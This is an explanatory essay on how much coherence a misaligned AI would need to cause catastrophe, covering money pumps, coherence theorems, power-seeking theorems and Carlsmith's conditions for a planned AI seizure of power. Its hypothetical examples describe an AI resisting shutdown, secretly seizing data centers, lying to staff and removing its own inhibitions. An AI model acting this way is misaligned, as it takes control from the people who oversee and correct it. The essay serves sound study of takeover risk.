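# How much coherence a misaligned AI would need to cause catastrophe

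## What do coherence and catastrophe mean here?

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how consistent a misaligned system would need to be to do great harm. An AI is misaligned when it acts towards outcomes that its developers and users did not intend. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) limits the term to cases caused by faults in the system's objectives. By that definition, a navigation program is misaligned if it sends cars down closed roads because it scores routes by distance alone, but not if it simply crashes.

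In the best-known story of AI catastrophe, the owner of a paperclip company tells a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI works out that the surest way is to overthrow governments and cover the Earth with factories. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein pointed out in a 2023 essay that this would require supercoherence as well as intelligence. By supercoherence he meant behavior far more consistent than that of any person or human institution. He observed that people, apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet, contradict themselves, change their aims and sabotage their own plans. If clever machines turn out the same way, their failures should look more like industrial accidents than like conquest. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-authored, makes a similar forecast based on experiments on AI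 models.

How reassuring this is depends on how far below supercoherence the danger begins. No single number can settle that, because "coherence" refers to several properties and "catastrophe" to several kinds of event. Sohl-Dickstein asked six scientists to sort 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by coherence, and he phrased the question in three ways: how well a single fixed goal explains the entity's behavior, how well the behavior fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how free the entity is of self-undermining behavior. The coherence rankings differed wildly, although the five raters who sorted the same list by intelligence broadly agreed. The wording may be part of the reason, since a person with a dozen unrelated hobbies who never undermines her own efforts would rank low on the first question and high on the third.

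### Five kinds of coherence

In general, coherence is the degree to which a system's goals, beliefs and actions fit together. A system can be more or less coherent in its preferences, in its beliefs, over time, across its separate runs and copies, and across subjects or situations.

Preference coherence means that choices can be ranked without contradiction, so that they could come from one fixed set of goals. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, and coffee to juice, should also prefer tea to juice. Preferences that each seem reasonable can still contradict one another. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book on decision theory, gives the example of a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she cannot taste a difference, she prefers the cup with less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and there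 she prefers the sweeter cup. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

Suppose she starts with A and would pay more than a dollar for each swap to a cup she prefers. A dealer offers C in exchange for A and one dollar, and she accepts. He then offers B for C and another dollar, and she accepts again. Finally he offers A for B and a third dollar, and she accepts that too. She now has the cup she started with and is three dollars poorer, and nothing in her preferences stops the dealer from repeating the trades. Philosophers call this a money pump.

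Foresight defeats this simple version. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can see that taking the second will lead her on to the third, and so to cup A with three dollars gone. She would sooner keep C with one dollar gone, so she stops there. But a cleverer dealer can arrange the offers differently:

1. She may pay one dollar and keep A for good.
2. If she refuses, she may swap A for B at no charge.
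3. If she refuses that as well, she may swap A for C at no charge, or simply keep A.

She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C over A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A-minus-a-dollar, and she prefers A-minus-a-dollar. Because she looked ahead, she pays a dollar for a cup she could have kept for free.

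The argument is a good one against the rationality of circular preferences, but it is weaker as a prediction of what agents with such preferences will do or become. These agents are exploited only if somebody knows about the circle and offers exactly the right swaps. The research group AI Impacts lists further conditions for the threat of loss to make an inconsistent entity reform itself: it must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to matter, the prospect of loss must actually move it to become coherent, and it must be able to change its own preferences. A person can have circular preferences about coffee for life and still be capable of running a bank or committing a serious crime.

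AI models do show contradictions of this sort. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 statements describing outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, ranging from a weak to a strong form of whatever made the outcome worth choosing. A model that prefers curing a mild illness to some fixed alternative should also prefer curing a grave illness to that alternative. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives and checked whether the model chose the outcome at least as often each time it improved. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, this held in 41.3 percent of the series when the model answered at once and in 58.6 percent when it could reason first. The test is strict because one small dip anywhere in the seven steps fails the whole series, so these figures do not mean that around half of the model's choices contradict one another. They are still evidence against the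 idea that a single consistent ranking determines all its choices.

A system's beliefs are coherent when they fit together in its world model, the internal picture of how things are and what follows from what that it uses to predict and plan. A traveler's beliefs are incoherent if she knows that her train leaves at nine and that the station is an hour away, but expects to catch the train by setting out at half past eight. A coherent world model can still be narrow. Carlsmith notes that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans with a model that covers only the Go board. He reserves the term "strategic awareness" for planners whose models extend to questions such as what would happen if the system had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

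Coherence over time has two parts. One is keeping the same goal, and the other is execution coherence, which means carrying out a chosen plan without dropping or undermining it. A student who gives up medicine for law has changed her goal, while one who still wants to be a doctor but sleeps through the entrance exam has failed in execution. Present-day language models are unsteady over time in at least one respect. According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), the characters they adopt drift in long conversations and in long sessions of working on a task alone.

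A model is consistent across runs and copies if its separate sessions aim at the same outcome in the same situation. This kind of consistency has no close human counterpart, because nobody can restart the same person many times. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, a question about being disconnected, the answer differed with nearly every sample. They measure this variation as error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance between runs rather than from a steady bias. A model whose runs disagree could still be consistent within each run, since each session might settle on a different aim and pursue it to the end.

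*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) treats having goals that are "consistent over time and across contexts" as a single property, distinct from having a stable personality between interactions. When assessing danger, it helps to separate consistency over time from consistency across contexts. An accountant who has been scrupulous with clients' money and reckless behind the wheel for thirty years is consistent over time but not across contexts. Clients who have seen only his bookkeeping would misjudge the risk of riding in his car.

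Coherence is distinct from capability. A thermostat set to 20 degrees is consistent, keeps the same target all year and behaves like every other thermostat of its make. It is harmless because it can only switch a boiler on and off, and it has no world model with which to plan anything else. A gifted engineer may change projects every few months and give conflicting accounts of her goals, yet still get far more done than her colleagues. Some systems also push towards a goal without consistently maximizing anything. The AI researcher Katja Grace calls these pseudo-agents.

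Sohl-Dickstein allows for the engineer in a caveat to his thesis. He suggests that the capability an entity can apply to an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. With invented figures, an agent of capability 100 that coherently applies 30 percent of it brings 30 units to the task, while an agent of capability 10 that applies 90 percent brings only 9, so the less coherent agent is more formidable. The formula doesn't specify which kind of coherence determines the fraction, and that is likely to vary with the harm in question.

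### Three sizes of harm

A severe accident is large-scale damage that neither the AI nor any person intended. An AI that sets drug doses for a chain of hospitals could cause one by misreading a unit of measurement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, separates such reliability problems from loss of control. It adds that AI agents raise the stakes because people have less chance to intervene before a failure does harm. A usable lower limit for "severe" is the catastrophic risk threshold in AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025): more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

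In a deliberate mass-casualty or infrastructure attack, such as releasing a pathogen or disabling a national power grid, the system chooses its actions because they will kill or destroy, or knowing that they will. The California threshold applies to attacks as well, but companies also plan for much larger ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which is more than a hundred times the California dollar figure. Attacks differ from accidents in how the harm comes about as well as in their usual scale, though a bad enough accident could kill more people than a failed attack.

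Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Carlsmith describes the end point as the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, preceded by a stage in which AI systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Takeover overlaps with the more common phrase "loss of control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition of that phrase, either in writing on AI or in other safety-critical industries. The *International AI Safety Report*'s fuller definition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". This covers more events than takeover does. For example, a program that copies itself from server to server and that nobody manages to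 delete would be out of control without governing anyone, and if people eventually removed it at great expense, the loss of control would not have been lasting.

### Power already held and power still to be gained

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. Money, computing capacity and access to other people's systems all qualify. An AI may do harm with the power that people have already given it, or it may first have to acquire more. An AI that seeks power would be working against the people who wanted to stop it, whereas nuclear contamination, in Carlsmith's comparison, is hard to clean up but is not trying to stay where it is. He argues that AIs that do not seek power may still cause a great deal of harm, but that this harm is "more easily limited by the power they already have", and they will not fight to keep their position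 when people intervene.

The argument is sound, but how reassuring it is depends on how much power people have handed over and how quickly they can take it back. An AI that already operates the switches of a national grid needs no further power to black out a country, and it may finish before anyone reaches the controls. Misusing power an AI already has can require less coherence than gaining power against opposition. The misuse can take a single action in a single run, so the AI doesn't have to keep a goal for even an hour, and its copies don't have to agree. To gain power against opposition, an AI has to take many steps that build on one another and keep what it gains while people try to take it back.

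A severe accident will usually involve power the AI already has. In an attack, the AI may already control the equipment it uses to cause destruction, or it may have to break into it first. Takeover nearly always involves acquiring power. Even if governments and companies had handed over control willingly, the AI would have to keep it once they wanted it back.

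## Does the case for AI takeover assume a perfectly consistent agent?

The best-known version of the case does. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lays that version out in order to look for gaps in it ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, which covers human extinction and comparably permanent losses). Once the premise about consistency is explicit, the argument runs like this:

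1. People will build AI systems more capable than any human, and each of these systems will maximize some utility function.
2. Most utility functions give a system reasons to gain control of as much as it can.
3. Developers do not know how to give a system exactly the goals they intend, so its utility function will probably be a wrong one.
4. Systems this capable could take control of the future from humanity, and by human standards the result would be about as bad as an empty universe.

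A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent that maximizes it calculates the expected utility of each action, which is the average of the numbers for the action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is, and takes the action with the highest average. For example, a delivery robot's utility function might assign 10 to a parcel that arrives on time, 4 to a late one and 0 to a lost one. A shortcut that gets half the parcels there on time and loses the other half has an expected utility of 5. The main road, which always makes the parcel late, has an expected utility of 4. A maximizer takes the shortcut every time it faces this choice.

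The claim that each system will maximize a utility function is a claim about coherence. A maximizer has perfect preference coherence and always takes the highest-scoring action available to it. The claim about control builds on this. It is a form of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals give reasons to seek the same means. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could have their way, since everything could be a red cube. But if either project might fail for lack of energy, each has a reason to take energy from the other. A maximizer acts on such a reason whenever doing so scores higher than anything else it could do. Grace allows for exceptions, such as a utility function that is easy to satisfy completely or one that concerns only the near future.

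### Systems that push towards a goal without maximizing

Grace objects that "goal-directed" can mean several things. People expect goal-directed AI because businesses find it useful, because training may produce it by accident, and because inconsistent agents supposedly do worse. Each of these reasons may favor systems that are goal-directed in some sense, but utility maximization is what makes so many goals deadly. A system can tend to bring about an outcome in many different circumstances and still pass up an excellent opportunity to do so.

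Grace calls such systems pseudo-agents. Strictly speaking, every agent is one, because always finding the best action would take more computation than any physical machine can do. She pictures something like a spectrum that starts with a thermostat, then a thermostat with a better heating algorithm, then one that also controls the windows. A system much further along keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the owner's culture and building a vast mining empire.

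Grace also imagines a machine made of a huge number of IF-THEN reflexes. If it is in the hallway, it moves north. If it is in the kitchen and its hands are by its legs, it raises them to its waist. With enough well-chosen reflexes, the machine could tidy a house reliably. But no part of it searches for ways to make houses tidy, so there is no reason to expect it to discover a strange new method, or to tidy reliably in a building unlike the ones its designers had in mind. It also has no reflex that makes it think about improving itself, so nothing pushes it to become more coherent.

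More sophisticated systems might have the same limits. Grace imagines an AI that makes strategic plans and market forecasts to make Walmart profitable, but never builds nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its designers didn't give it that kind of behavior. Buyers may even prefer such systems. If maximizers do great damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, they will presumably cause their owners smaller problems too. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to those who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways.

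How reassuring this is depends on two unknown quantities. One is how far the pressures towards goal-directedness, which have finite strength, will push a given system in a given time. The other is how much goal-directedness is enough for disaster, on a scale from a rock to a utility maximizer. Grace objects that people who argue from the existence of such pressures have measured neither quantity.

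The level of coherence an AI would need to cause a catastrophe is unmeasured, so it could also be low. Grace remarks in passing that humans may not be very far along the spectrum, but "seem enough like utility-maximizers already to be alarming". If a being with a person's muddled goals and much greater abilities would be dangerous, then the danger begins well short of maximization, and people would not be much safer just because every real agent is a pseudo-agent. Her objection is strong against anyone who infers catastrophe simply from an AI having goals, but it gives no reason to think that an AI would need to be more consistent than a person to cause one.

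### Hard objectives in place of perfect consistency

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) make the case for AI takeover without assuming that the AI maximizes utility. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective comes about, however it works internally. They expect people to build such systems simply because people have objectives they want to achieve. They think the danger depends on how difficult those objectives are.

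They agree that an AI could drive a car from one place to another without being dangerous in this way. But a system that reliably achieves something humanity as a whole currently cannot, such as preventing all diseases, must almost by definition find methods that no person has found. They argue that most of those methods will include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes objectives harder over time. One party might win an election with an AI that is merely very good at placing advertisements, but once the other party has one too, winning requires beating a powerful ad-placing AI.

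Jenner and Treutlein accept that people will mostly avoid building systems they know will lead to bad outcomes, but they worry that people won't know. Outcomes may get worse so gradually that nobody notices, or the methods that control AI systems may work up to some level of capability and then fail quite suddenly.

This version of the argument requires less coherence than the classic one, and a different kind. A system that reliably prevents diseases has to carry its plans through in most of its runs, but its preferences about everything outside medicine could be as circular as the coffee drinker's. The argument now depends more on the claim that most new routes to a hard objective involve acquiring power. That claim is plausible for objectives that other people will resist, like winning an election, but less so for a hard problem in pure mathematics, where a new route may require only thought.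 Jenner and Treutlein admit to relying on "fuzzy intuitions" about whether particular objectives are hard enough to make the plans for them catastrophic.

### Does the threat of exploitation produce maximizers?

Defenders of the classic argument also claim that a sufficiently advanced agent will behave as if it maximized expected utility. They reason that others could otherwise exploit it with schemes like the money pump, and that a sufficiently advanced agent will not let that happen. Writers on AI safety call this a coherence argument, and they often add that "coherence theorems" support it.

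Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, went through the theorems that these writers cite and found none which proves that every non-maximizer is open to exploitation. The most famous is the Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. According to it, an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
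- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

The theorem doesn't address what happens to an agent that violates these conditions. The Dutch book arguments show that someone can trap an agent in a set of bets that guarantees a loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, but they put no limits on its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem links avoidable losses to maximization, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

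The remaining arguments, money pumps, also rest on assumptions. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson claims to have compelling money-pump arguments that rationality requires completeness, transitivity and independence. Thornley focuses on completeness because Gustafsson's arguments for the other conditions assume it. Suppose a woman has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference with the dollar added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

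A gap can cost her money. Suppose she owns the egg and a dollar. A dealer offers her the album in exchange for both, and then offers her the egg alone in exchange for the album. She can make both swaps without acting against her preferences, and she would end up a dollar poorer. But she can also refuse, and a simple rule protects her: never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Since she gave up the egg with the dollar, she refuses the egg without it and keeps the album. Thornley argues that an agent can always follow this rule without acting against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows the offers in advance and that it can reason backwards from the last one. The rule protects it against every money pump used to argue that preferences must be complete.

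The woman now reliably takes the album over the egg, but only because of what she gave up. If she had started with the album and a dollar and swapped them for the egg, she would have kept the egg under the same rule. No single fixed ranking explains both series of trades, so the rule has not simply filled in the missing preference, contrary to one reply. She is still not a utility maximizer, and nobody has exploited her.

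Thornley's critique is a convincing reply to the claim that advanced agents must be maximizers as a matter of mathematics alone, but it does not show that agents with incomplete preferences are safe. The woman who cannot choose between the egg and the album may still firmly prefer having enough money for both, and an AI with incomplete preferences could have just as clear an interest in power.

### Counting the goals that favor power

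The mathematical work on power-seeking helps show how much consistency the claim about control needs. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied agents in Markov decision processes, which are models with a finite set of states, or situations, and a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each state. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that gets as much reward over time as possible. The power of a state is roughly how much reward an agent could get from there, averaged across many reward functions.

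For example, a self-driving car comes to a fork in the road. The left road leads only to town A, and the right road leads to a crossroads from which the car can reach B, C or D. The car's goal is a ranking of the four towns, worth 4 points for the best and 1 for the worst, and there are 24 possible rankings. Town A comes top in 6 of them, and B, C or D comes top in the other 18, so a car that always chooses perfectly turns right for three-quarters of the possible goals. The right road also gives the car more power, in the sense that the best town within reach is worth 3.75 points on average over all the rankings, compared with 2.5 on the left road.

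Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind for many environments. They take any reward function and produce all its variants by changing which states get which rewards. Under certain conditions, when one action leads to a larger but otherwise similar set of options, at least as many variants favor that action as favor the alternative. For takeover, the most important application is shutdown. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck in a single "game over" state, while one who escapes can still reach thousands of different outcomes. Escaping is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring system. Turner and colleagues suggest that, for the same reason, agents that maximize their average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

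The proofs cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with the weaker assumption that the decision-maker is retargetable. This means that whenever its goal leads it to choose from the smaller set of outcomes, some rearrangement of that goal would lead it to choose from the larger set. If each such goal has *n* distinct rearrangements, at least *n* times as many goals lead it to choose from the larger set as from the smaller one. In the car's case *n* is 3, because A can swap places in the ranking with B, C or D.

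Now suppose that 40 percent of the time, the car ignores its ranking and drives to a random town. When A is its favorite, it turns right 30 percent of the time, because three in four of its random picks are to the right. When its favorite is B, C or D, it turns right 90 percent of the time. The average over all 24 rankings is 75 percent, the same as for a car that always follows its ranking. Picking at random more often doesn't change this average, but once the car does so more than two-thirds of the time, it turns right more often than left even when A is its favorite.

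Noise in the steering, by contrast, weakens the car's tendency to turn right. If a coin toss decides the turn at the fork 40 percent of the time, the car turns right in only 65 percent of cases on average, and if a coin toss always decides, the car has no tendency either way. Turner and Tadepalli likewise distinguish turning a steering wheel at random from driving to a random destination.

| How the car chooses | Turns right when A is its favorite | Turns right when B, C or D is its favorite | Average over all goals |
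|---|---|---|---|
| Always drives to its favorite town | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Picks a random town 40% of the time | 30% | 90% | 75% |
| Tosses a coin at the fork 40% of the time | 20% | 80% | 65% |
| Always turns left | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A car that always turns left is what Turner and Tadepalli call a stubborn decision-maker. Their result does not apply to it, because changing its goal would not change what it does.

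The tendency to keep options open therefore doesn't depend on preference coherence. A car that picks a new town at random every morning has no stable goal, but it still usually turns right. Reaching the town requires competence as well as execution coherence, which is one of Carlsmith's conditions for a planned seizure of power. DQN, an early game-playing program, was too poor at exploring to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no change in its rewards could have made it head for the rooms beyond. Turner and Tadepalli think that a later program, Go-Explore, would respond to such changes because it is much better at exploring.

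Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, since a method that can train a system for many tasks is more useful than one that works for a single task. In their analysis of trained systems, retargetability is a property of the training method, while the tendency to seek power appears in the systems it produces. So an individual system could be hard to redirect to new goals and still seek power, if most of the goals its developers might have trained into it would have led it to do so. Turner and Tadepalli state that their results do not prove that anyone will build a misaligned system that seeks power over the world.

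### From some power to catastrophe

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how well we can predict an agent's behavior from the general usefulness of power. He assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, though he doubts that the threat of exploitation would turn advanced agents into maximizers. He concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that it may not predict very much. In many situations, nobody can say which of an agent's options offers more power without knowing what the agent wants. For instance, a laboratory and a television station are useful for different things, and we can't predict which one an agent would take just from its general interest in power.

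Tarsney finds the prediction more informative for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If an option would let an agent bring about any outcome it liked, no other option could be better for it, whatever its goal. This might also hold for somewhat inconsistent agents, because choosing correctly between a vast advantage and a small one takes less precision than choosing between two similar ones. But the agent must first reach a position where it could gain near-absolute power, and the usefulness of power does not guarantee that it can get there.

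Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even a real tendency to seek power would not be enough for catastrophe. Even if power would help with many goals, it doesn't follow that many kinds of agents will pursue it. The case for takeover requires the still stronger claim that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care so little about people, or so much about something else, that it found disempowering everyone acceptable.

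He does not think that the power-seeking theorems establish this, because avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering people. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's point that disempowering humanity might close off options by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with. He also questions whether counting states can predict behavior. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it does something harmless like counting sheep. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. Similarly, in the car example, replacing town A with ten almost identical villages would put the car's favorite destination on the left road for 10 goals out of every 13. If agents really would choose Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them safe. But if a sophisticated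 agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being switched off, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

Developers do not pick an AI's goals by shuffling rewards at random, so a count of possible goals is informative only when combined with evidence about which goals training actually produces. Thorstad illustrates this with his own preference for helping an old lady across the street over robbing her. Swapping the values he puts on those two outcomes describes someone who would rather rob her, but it does not follow that he could easily have become that person. Turner and colleagues partly concede the point when they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

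Thorstad offers a little of that evidence. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect every living person with tumors to speed up its research. The model answered no and gave sensible moral reasons, which shows that it could recognize what was wrong with the plan. The answer is much weaker evidence of how a more capable system would act during weeks of work with real tools, and a single answer is little evidence of what the model would do in other runs.

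If an AI has many values that hold one another in check, as Thorstad thinks likely, consistency can also make it safer. In the classic argument, consistency is dangerous because it keeps an AI working towards one goal regardless of the harm to people. But if concern for people is what restrains an AI, that concern has to hold in every run and every situation where the AI could do serious damage, because a single lapse could be enough to do it. An AI that gives weight to human welfare in most of its runs is less coherent than one that always does, and it is also more dangerous.

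## What consistency does a planned seizure of power require?

An AI that already has the power to do serious harm can cause it through a single lapse. Gaining power usually takes longer. Carlsmith's essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* lists what would have to be true of an AI that gained power as part of a plan, which he calls a "rogue" AI. The power it seeks can include freedom, survival and protection against changes to its goals.

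Carlsmith sets four conditions on the AI's agency. It must be able to make plans, its planning must determine what it does, it must carry out the plan it chooses, and it must have considered a plan that involves seizing power. Its motives must also include concern for some outcome in the world and reach far enough into the future. Given its options and everything it cares about, seizing power must look better to it than the best alternative. The AI only has to think about how likely different courses of action are and give the likelier ones more weight, and Carlsmith does not assume that it has a consistent utility function.

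### From making a plan to carrying it out

To plan, an AI searches through possible courses of action, compares them by some criteria and acts on the one it prefers. The criteria have to stay the same during the comparison. If the AI judged one option by its speed and the next by its secrecy, its choice would be close to random. Its beliefs about the steps also have to fit together well enough for the plan to work. An AI that couldn't plan could still cause an accident or repeat a harmful routine, but it couldn't put together a new route to power. An AI that can plan a seizure of power can still change its criteria from one decision to the next and plan badly in every other subject.

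Some systems can plan without acting on their plans. Carlsmith points out that a language model can write a decent business plan without choosing its words by predicting their effects. Such a model could also write an excellent plan for a coup, but the plan wouldn't lead to a coup unless somebody acted on it. A planned seizure of power requires the AI's planning to control its behavior in that case, but not in everything else it does. People often act without planning too.

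Execution coherence, or carrying out the plan, is the condition that most directly concerns consistency over time. Carlsmith notes that people often fail here, as when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't. An AI that failed in the same way might copy itself to an outside server and then report the breach to its developers the next day. Carlsmith requires only "adequate" coherence, which allows for mistakes and delays. The AI can also change its methods any number of times, provided it keeps pursuing the same goal. How many lapses it can make and still succeed depends on the length of the plan and on whether it can repair them.

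An AI could do all this and still never think of seizing power. Most people have never considered embezzling from their employer, and would reject the idea at once if they did. Their motives already protect the employer, so never having thought of it adds little protection. But Carlsmith also imagines a sociopath who feels no guilt and would gladly rob his elderly neighbor, but never thinks of it. Relying on an AI to overlook the idea in this way is more worrying, because people would be safe only as long as a superintelligent AI kept failing to think of seizing power.

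This condition requires the AI to connect what it wants with what it knows, but it has to do so only once. Inconsistency across runs therefore offers little protection. If the idea came up in one run out of 100,000, it would come up about ten times in a million runs. Each of those ten runs would still have to carry the plan through.

### One motive that lasts

Power is useful for bringing about outcomes, so an AI has this kind of reason to seek power only if it cares at least a little about some outcome. An AI that cared only about following a recipe correctly would have no reason to acquire a data center. The outcome need not be the AI's ultimate goal. Carlsmith describes an AI that wants only to act in ways an ideal, hypothetical judge would approve of. If the judge would want the AI to bring about a particular result, the AI has a reason to seek power that helps it do so. Training might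 also produce an AI that values power for its own sake, but Carlsmith sets this possibility aside because it depends on specific claims about which motives training produces.

The AI must also care about outcomes far enough ahead to gain the power and then use it. An AI that has ten minutes to finish a programming task and doesn't care about anything later may not have time to break into other computers for extra processing power. Carlsmith expects many of the most dangerous kinds of power-seeking to take a fair amount of patience, and the agents he usually has in mind care about results more than a month away. The time horizon of an AI's motives can be much shorter than the longest task it can complete.

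He sees no strong commercial case for AIs that care about the whole future. But customers will want an AI to help a company grow over the next five years or to look after their retirement savings. A very long horizon could still arise by accident, if an AI trained to be harmless comes to interpret this as minimizing harm even in the distant future.

An AI can meet these conditions and still be inconsistent in many ways. For example, an AI running a five-year program to develop a malaria vaccine might prefer animal trials to cell cultures, cell cultures to simulations, and simulations to animal trials. Its opinions about art and politics might change from one conversation to the next. But it could still want to finish the vaccine throughout the program, and it would need the company's computers to analyze the results whichever method it used. Its circular preferences would give it no reason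 to turn down control of the company's data centers. They would matter if they made it restart the research every week, or if someone who knew about them could exploit them to get the data centers back through trades.

A planned seizure of power therefore requires the AI to carry out the plan and to have one lasting motive for doing so. Its other preferences can be inconsistent, as long as they don't interfere with the plan.

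Its copies don't necessarily have to agree either. Carlsmith counts each copy of a model as a separate AI, and a copy acting alone doesn't need to coordinate with anyone. If the plan takes many copies, they have to be able and willing to work together. Shared goals make this easier, and copies of the same model are more likely to share them. But each copy might want power only for itself, as clones of a ruthless egoist would. Such copies could still make a deal, but each would expect a smaller share of the power and so have less reason to take part.

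### When a second motive stands in the way

Suppose the company may cut the vaccine program's budget. The AI can carry on and hope for the best, or it can secretly take control of the data centers so that nobody can end the program. Carlsmith identifies four attitudes that bear on a choice like this, alongside the AI's estimate of its chances. With invented values, they might be:

- Satisfaction, or how good the AI finds its best option that doesn't involve seizing power. Carrying on is worth 30 points to it.
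- Ambition, or how much it values the power it would gain. With the data centers it could finish the vaccine, which is worth 100 points.
- Inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way. It would have to lie to the staff, and it may have an aversion to lying.
- Failure aversion, or how much it wants to avoid trying and failing. The company would cancel the program, which is worth minus 20 points.

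At even odds, the attempt has an expected value of half of 100 plus half of minus 20, or 40 points, before subtracting anything for the lies. An AI that compared its options more roughly would still have to weigh the odds, the possible outcomes and the lies.

| Chance of success | Cost of lying | Value of the attempt | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 40 | Seizes the data centers |
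| 50% | 30 | 10 | Carries on |
| 95% | 30 | 64 | Seizes the data centers |
| 95% | 70 | 24 | Carries on |
| 95%, by a route that needs no lies | 0 | 94 | Seizes the data centers |

A moderate aversion to lying stops the AI from trying to seize power when its chances are even, but not when it is almost sure to succeed. A strong aversion stops it in both cases, unless it can gain access without lying, such as by using an old password that nobody asks about.

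Carlsmith uses this framework to explain why the classic argument that AI would take over can rest on such weak assumptions about the AI's motives. The argument usually assumes a superintelligent AI that could take over the world very easily and by many different routes. Such an AI needn't worry about failure, and it can probably find a route that its inhibitions don't block, so even a slight preference for having power would be enough to motivate a takeover. He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would be in this position if capabilities rose extremely fast. But this is not obvious, because other powerful AIs would exist by then, and people could use some of them to guard against a takeover.

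He also doubts that an AI could always get around its inhibitions so easily. Developers who could really control those inhibitions might add aversions to manipulation, to hacking, and to any action that people would disapprove of at the time. Together these might block most of the routes to power. As long as the AI's success is uncertain, developers can also combine moderate inhibitions with security that lowers its chances, much as societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

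A conflicting motive can also take effect after the AI has made its choice. If the vaccine AI's aversion to lying is weak on the day it decides but returns when an engineer asks it a direct question, it may confess, and the plan then fails for lack of execution coherence. An aversion that varies like this gives less protection against a quick seizure than against a slow one. A seizure that takes an hour could be over before the aversion returns, while one that takes a year would need the aversion to stay weak, or to go untested, for the whole year.

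The AI might also try to get rid of the scruple. Carlsmith compares some inhibitions to a phobia that a person considers irrational and would remove if she could. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe* (2024) gives a similar example, in which developers train an AI to make money legally by penalizing it whenever they catch it stealing. The AI might learn to value honest business, or it might learn only to make money, along with a separate mechanism that rejects actions resembling theft. The two would look the same during training. Later, the second kind of AI might pay other people to steal for it, or remove the mechanism altogether, which would make it more coherent and more dangerous.

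### Does long scientific work already require this much coherence?

Developers are deliberately building AIs that meet many of these conditions, because a good assistant or employee meets them too. Carlsmith thought that the agents available when he wrote already planned, acted on their plans, followed them through and cared about outcomes, at least weakly. He found it harder to tell whether they looked far enough ahead, or whether they considered plans for seizing power.

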